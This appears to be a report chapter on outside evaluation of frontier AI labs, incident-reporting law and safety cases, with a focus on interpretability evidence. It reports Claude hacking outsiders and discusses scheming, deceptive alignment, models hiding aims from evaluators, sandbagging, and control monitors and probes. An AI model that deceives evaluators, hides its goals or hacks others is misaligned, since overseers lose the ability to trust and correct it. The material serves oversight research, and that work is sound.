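In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a public argument over how Anthropic balances safety and business. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed actions that he thought contradicted the company's stated mission, including $500 billion of computing deals and the end of its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the deals ordinary business and defended ending the commitment as necessary flexibility.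 He also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying the Mythos model and supporting California's AI law. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

One item on Calvin's list is Anthropic's explanation to Congress of incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. The company wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. A misconfiguration and a misaligned model can both contribute to an incident, and a developer has an interest in stressing the misconfiguration. Bordt and colleagues' bank could likewise choose which explanation to give.

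### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun doing this with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside the banks they supervise.

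METR may publish its findings without a veto from Anthropic. But Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

METR's first major report under such terms, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes more than eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

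According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much of the assessment they must take on trust.

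Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The November assessment also shows what private access can achieve. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both descriptions fit the number, but only someone who had seen it could notice that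 the company had chosen between them.

This mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for such acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had already disagreed with the company in May, when it published a review (METR, 2026) finding that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, together with an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

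*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR staff with such ties, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke its access at any time. METR's published criticisms are evidence against simple capture, but they don't address Anthropic's power to revoke access, which a bank does not have over its examiners.

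### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access in September. That month the company published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

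The details differ, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the organisations' own statements make clear.

| Assessor | Subject | Readers and limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two public reports. OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
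| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, the company's monitors | Public findings, under OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A public report, with redactions and nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by reading model internals | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

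Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but also lets the company withhold confirmation of an accurate remark.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, sets out the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff get access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any requests for more access, and Transluce will disclose which requests were declined. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce states that this access is not comparable to employee-level access.

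The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because misbehaviour may appear first in models the company has not released. But the unredacted findings, including those about internal models, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority to oversee safety at the company.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list,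 and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

A similar problem arose during the announced visits to PIP, where the inspectors saw what the company had prepared. OpenAI's assessors will see far more than TÜV Rheinland did, including training data and model checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). But they also depend on the company to tell them about anything they don't yet know to ask for.

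### Three dismissals

The assessors began work soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved contact with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

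Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers said in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

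Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the researchers' fear that the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". A company must be able to protect secrets, but the public evidence does not settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published the details that would show whether these researchers disclosed any. Whatever happened in October, if employees believe that a misjudged message to an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably tell the next evaluator less. The survey of Boeing's representatives measured a similar worry.

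### Goodfire's position

Of the four assessors, only Goodfire has an assignment centred on interpretability, and its relationship with OpenAI is the most complicated. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times as OpenAI tried to understand the summer's security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* says the talks were about "a possible acquisition or partnership" and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined to sell because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't.

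Goodfire's investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. OpenAI, as a possible buyer, might therefore welcome a favourable finding about its models, while Anthropic might welcome an unfavourable one. This does not show that Goodfire's researchers would distort a result, and turning down such a large sum suggests that the company places some value on independence. However, Anthropic's own criteria exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. An evaluator of OpenAI that might one day accept an offer from it would not fully meet the spirit of that rule.

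How much this conflict of interest matters depends on how OpenAI uses the findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and a contractor that helps OpenAI find faults in its training has a strong reason to find them. The conflict would become serious if OpenAI cited Goodfire's work to persuade outsiders that a model was safe.

### What the law requires

No law requires these arrangements, and existing laws mainly require developers to document risks, not to explain a model's computation. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including random samples of inputs and outputs from their evaluations. They also use independent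 outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code mentions transparency into a model's chain of thought, but only as an example of an emerging safety measure.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and the role outside evaluators played. They must regularly send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally. A developer may redact trade secrets but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues, but it does not list outside evaluators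 among the protected recipients.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. A developer could include an interpretability result in any of these filings but can comply without one.

| | Medical device in the EU | Airliner in the US | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check before release | Notified body, paid by the manufacturer | FAA, partly through the manufacturer's employees | The developer, with evaluators it selects |
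| Who can refuse release | The notified body, by withholding a certificate | The FAA | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 24 hours for specified failures | 2 to 15 days under the EU code; 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; 72 hours in New York from 2027 |

The frontier rules most resemble the older ones in incident reporting. Frontier incidents are harder to recognise, though, because a surgeon can see a ruptured implant, while a developer may need to read a model's reasoning or activations to know that an incident has happened.

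Liability is less settled. Courts can make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, and the PIP litigation eventually extended to the notified body too. Frontier developers that break the new AI rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation in California and up to 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act. Claims by injured people mostly rely on general law that courts have only begun to apply to AI. In the EU, new liability rules for products sold from 9 December 2026 treat software, including AI, as a product. Under these rules, a court presumes that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce. That gives developers a reason to keep evidence about how their models work, and perhaps also to avoid creating evidence that might count against them.

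The largest difference is the power to refuse approval. The European Commission can tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model already on the market, and fine it for not complying, but the model needs no certificate before release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it is part of the foundation that controls the company. METR, Apollo and Transluce can publish a warning, subject to redaction, but the developer can release the model anyway.

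## Safety cases and the place of interpretability in them

Outsiders can judge a developer's decision to release a frontier model only if the developer explains why it considers the model safe. Engineers in older industries write this explanation as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Frontier developers and governments have borrowed the safety case more deliberately than any other norm from safety engineering.

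*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace and rail engineers also write them, and by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in a standard graphical notation.

### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. For the runway network, the claim might be that it finds the runway in 99.9% of landings within its operational design domain (ODD). The evidence would be a test on unseen images, and the argument would be that these images represent the ODD and that the network will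 work the same way in flight. Without that argument, the evidence shows only how the network did on the test images.

The engineers also have to state their assumptions and doubts. They may assume that the crew keeps the camera lens clean, and leave another team to show that it does. They may doubt that they have enough images of wet runways at dusk. In the graphical notation, a diamond marks a claim that isn't yet fully supported, so a reviewer can see the gap.

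Lee and colleagues explain that the method suited systems built to a precise specification, where the same input always gave the same output and engineers could analyse failures in advance. Developers discover much of what a large AI model can do only after training it. A company that builds on someone else's model may also find that the supplier has changed it.

### Interpretability in the case for a medical model

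AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine-learning components, has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument. The process yields 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for software that brakes for pedestrians.

Interpretability has a small role in this process. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) mentions it mainly as a property that human experts may need to evaluate at the verification stage. Its example is a system that draws a map of the tissue in a retinal scan. The developer could show clinicians the map without the diagnosis to check that they can interpret it. Faithfulness is less of a worry with this map than with a heatmap because, as Picardi and Habli describe,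 a second network uses the map to make its recommendation.

Ward and Habli (2020) proposed a separate assurance argument for interpretability in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*. Developers who follow the pattern have to show that they use the right method, in the right setting, at the right time and for the right audience. For a model that reads mammograms, a heatmap might suit a developer looking for scanner marks before approval, but not a radiologist with a minute per exam. After a missed cancer, an investigator needs an explanation of the model's output for that exam, while a developer choosing between networks needs to know what each generally relies on.

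Ward's guidance in *Interpretability requirements* similarly matches global explanations to developers and local ones to end users. A companion page, *Interpretability evaluation*, treats faithfulness as a separate check, which a developer could fail even after choosing a suitable audience and time for an explanation.

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) presents a partial safety case that shows what explanations can contribute. The case covers a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Its top claim is that the network meets the requirement for timely prediction. To justify using an opaque network, the paper reports an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for the best interpretable model.

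They then use three kinds of explanation as evidence:

- **Training data.** A version of the network trained partly on patients who had needed the ventilator again within 48 hours wrongly judged one test patient ready. Three such patients were among the 15 training examples that did most to cause the error, so the team left this group out.
- **Clinical sense.** A ranking of the inputs put the patient's level of sedation and oxygen supply near the top, and ethnicity, gender and age near zero, as clinicians expected.
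- **Robustness.** For one patient, the counterfactual explanations changed at least five of the 25 inputs to reverse the prediction.

The ranking is the weakest of these, because its agreement with clinicians shows that it is plausible but not that it is faithful. Jia and colleagues give general reasons for their choice of ranking method, but a test on networks with planted faults would have supported it better. They mark the robustness claim as unfinished because they examined only one patient, and even for that patient the search might have missed a smaller change. They conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot assure safety by themselves.

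Manufacturers have relied on explanations even less. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS with the practice of two companies, one of which made a mammogram reader. Both companies inferred safety mostly from performance figures. Interpretability was the only extra type of safety requirement that came up in the discussions.

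### Which frontier claims lean on interpretability

Much of the work on frontier safety cases starts from a 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues, who distinguish four arguments. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it (control), that it would not try (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference). The AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases the same year. According to Feakins and colleagues, its researchers built on Clymer's framework in a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability, and in a sketch of a safety case based on control.

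Inability arguments rest mainly on capability tests, although a developer may want interpretability to check that the model is not deliberately underperforming. In a control argument, a probe can be one of the monitors, and testers can measure how often it catches staged misbehaviour. Trustworthiness arguments depend on interpretability most, because good behaviour in tests does not show why the model behaved well.

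Most authors give interpretability limited weight. Lee and colleagues list mechanistic evidence as one of seven kinds of evidence, and add that arguments that depend on understanding each component cannot fully apply to large neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether anyone can verify that a specific harmful mechanism is absent.

Feakins and colleagues drew up their own example safety case, whose top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. One branch concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while keeping a different goal. Interpretability would contribute the finding that the model recognised tests in fewer than X% of examples, where X is a placeholder because the case is only an illustration. The other evidence would come from training methods and monitoring. Even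 a low figure would only justify more trust in the test results, without showing what the model is trying to achieve.

Developers have published more sketches and test results than full safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and in 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of components for future cases, one of them built on interpretability. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method had cut scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues read this as an implicit safety argument. That argument holds only if the model behaves outside the tests as it did in them.

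In its risk reports, Anthropic argues more openly from evidence to a conclusion, so METR could challenge the reasoning in one of them. That would be hard to do with a list of test scores.

### One argument for two claims

Suppose one developer claims that its mammogram-reading model does not rely on scanner marks, and another claims that its general-purpose model is not pursuing a hidden goal. Both can argue that they have defined the fault, that their methods would find it if it were present, that the methods found nothing, and that conditions in deployment will not be different enough from those in testing to matter.

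| Part of the case | No reliance on scanner marks | No hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Screening exams from listed machines | Any request, including long tasks with outside tools |
| Definition of the fault | Adding or removing a mark moves the cancer score by more than a set amount | The model works towards a goal it conceals, perhaps only in rare conditions |
| Evidence that the method works | Heatmaps tried on networks with and without planted marks | Probes and other tools tried on models with and without planted aims |
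| Search for the fault | Heatmaps, then exams with marks erased, added or swapped | Probes, steering, varied prompts, a search of the training data |
| Independent check | Biopsy results from hospitals and machines absent from training | Behaviour in tests and in use |
| Main assumption | Marks in service resemble those tested | A real aim would resemble the planted ones |

The developer gets the best evidence about scanner marks by pasting one onto exams without cancer and measuring how far the score rises. This test hardly requires an explanation of how the network works. Heatmaps help to find marks that nobody had considered, as they did with the tag on the horse pictures. The network might still rely on a signal that heatmaps tend to miss, such as a faint blur. If it did, its accuracy would probably fall on machines that do not produce that signal, and the biopsy results would reveal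 the drop.

The first weakness in the claim about a hidden aim is its definition. There is no agreed threshold for when a tendency, such as flattering users, becomes an aim, and the developer cannot paste an aim into a conversation and measure the effect. The evidence about methods is also weaker, because auditing games have covered few kinds of planted aim and the results depend on how researchers planted the aims.

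The greatest loss comes at the independent check. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model which hides an aim during evaluation leaves the same record of behaviour as a model that never had one. The cost of this is easy to calculate:

odds of a fault after a clean result = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

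Suppose each developer starts with a 10% chance that its model has a fault. If a method detects 90% of networks that rely on marks and falsely flags 5% of those that don't, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.2%. But if a model with a hidden aim passes the tests exactly as often as one without, the chance stays at 10% however many of them the model passes.

Interpretability can help by making the two rates differ. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. Those figures apply only to the kinds of deception the researchers staged, so they do not show how strongly a clean result counts as evidence against other kinds of hidden aim.

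The developer could instead make a narrower claim, for example that suppressing the model's recognition of tests does not increase misbehaviour on a listed set of coding tasks. Or it could make a control argument that its safeguards would hold even if the model had a hidden aim. This argument does not require knowing the model's aims, but it fails if the safeguards fail.

### A proposed trial of internal evidence

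Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the claim. They think behavioural tests are often adequate for claims about bias or specific abilities. For claims about hidden aims, they propose adding evidence from inside the model, starting with a voluntary pilot.

In the pilot, a developer would make a claim such as "the model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons" and support it with three kinds of evidence. A probe would have to recognise the relevant prompts with an AUC of at least 0.95. Activation patching would have to identify components whose removal lowers the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. A comparison of the model before and after safety training would have to show that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during that training. Outside verifiers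 would repeat the work on sealed hardware, within a fixed computing budget, and publish the result whether or not it held up.

Any one of these results could mislead, but Seth and Sankarapu hope that agreement among them will be harder to produce by accident or gaming. They take seriously the objection that the pilot could replace fragile behavioural evidence with fragile internal evidence. If verifiers cannot reliably reproduce the results, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

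A more basic limit is that the pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases, which excludes "the model has no hidden aim". The pilot would improve the evidence for refusals, which behavioural tests already assess fairly well, but it would not settle whether a model has hidden aims, the question that best shows why internal evidence is needed. Seth and Sankarapu also consider the patching and training comparisons aspirational for models with 405 billion weights or more, while probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible at 7 to 70 billion.

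### The form without the practice

Feakins and colleagues argue that alignment researchers have adopted the form of the safety case without much of the practice around it. Aerospace engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the case. Frontier safety cases mostly concern the moment of deployment. In effect, developers call a model safe because they looked for problems at the end and found none.

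They also find mistakes in how safety cases are structured. One template includes evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They worry more about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork for approving a decision already made. They recommend identifying hazards from the start, keeping a log of them, and making someone responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

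Following this advice would change the stage at which developers use interpretability. If a probe picked up signs of deception halfway through training, the developer could change the training, and the safety case would record both the signal and the change. Goodfire's work on training at OpenAI fits this approach better than an audit just before release would.

Some of the work that Feakins and colleagues criticise had already moved in this direction. Clymer and colleagues wrote that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training, and Hilton and colleagues discuss steps during development, though Feakins and colleagues find the discussion thin. Lee and colleagues offer a stronger defence by arguing that modern AI breaks the assumptions behind classical safety cases, so a faithful copy would not work either. Their argument is a good reason not to expect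 a fault analysis of every component, but it does not justify omitting a hazard log.

Feakins and colleagues hold frontier developers to the standard of aerospace and nuclear engineering, which makers of narrow models have also struggled to meet. Neither of the medical AI manufacturers in Laher and colleagues' review explicitly derived safety requirements for its network from the risks of the whole system.

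The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases more generally. Feakins and colleagues report his view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. In practice, this depends on whether the developer would delay or abandon a model if the argument failed.

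### Evidence for auditors and insurers

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes a much larger role for interpretability, as the evidence base for private audits, certification, insurance and purchasing. Developers would design models for inspection from the start. Permanent logs would link outputs to the circuits that produced them. Certifiers would repeat standard interventions on each new version to check that important circuits still behaved the same way, and insurers would assess how robust those circuits were.

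*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (ICML 2026) sets out eight requirements for mechanistic audits. They cover a process in which experts in a field, such as doctors, define the safety properties, and technical auditors locate and validate the relevant circuits. The auditors then translate their explanations into the field's own terms and estimate how much of the behaviour each explanation covers. Finally, they check that any corrections last and have no harmful side effects. Current methods do not meet two of the requirements: finding circuits automatically at scale, and translating explanations faithfully while measuring their coverage.

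An insurer would need both an explanation of a model's behaviour and a figure for how much of that behaviour the explanation covers. Suppose an auditor finds a circuit that accounts for a model's refusals on 80% of dangerous prompts. The insurer's losses may well come from the other 20%, and without a coverage figure it would not know that the circuit left those prompts unexplained. Insurers can use other evidence in the meantime. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) note in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that insurers may ask for proof that a company has met regulatory requirements, and may impose stricter standards of their own.

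Sengupta and colleagues concede that mechanistic work needs a lot of expert labour, does not yet scale to frontier models, and may yield several valid explanations of the same behaviour. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling story gives auditors false confidence. By 2026, two of the three, Seth and Sankarapu, were writing that interpretability was not mature enough to close the gap on its own. Their earlier proposal is therefore better read as a design for future models than as a service auditors could sell today.

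An auditor who relies on an interpretability result also relies on the research behind it, which may turn out to be wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, 2026) proposes guidelines verified by experts and a system that tracks the arguments each finding depends on. If a later study refuted the basis for a probe, a developer could then find every safety case that relied on that probe.
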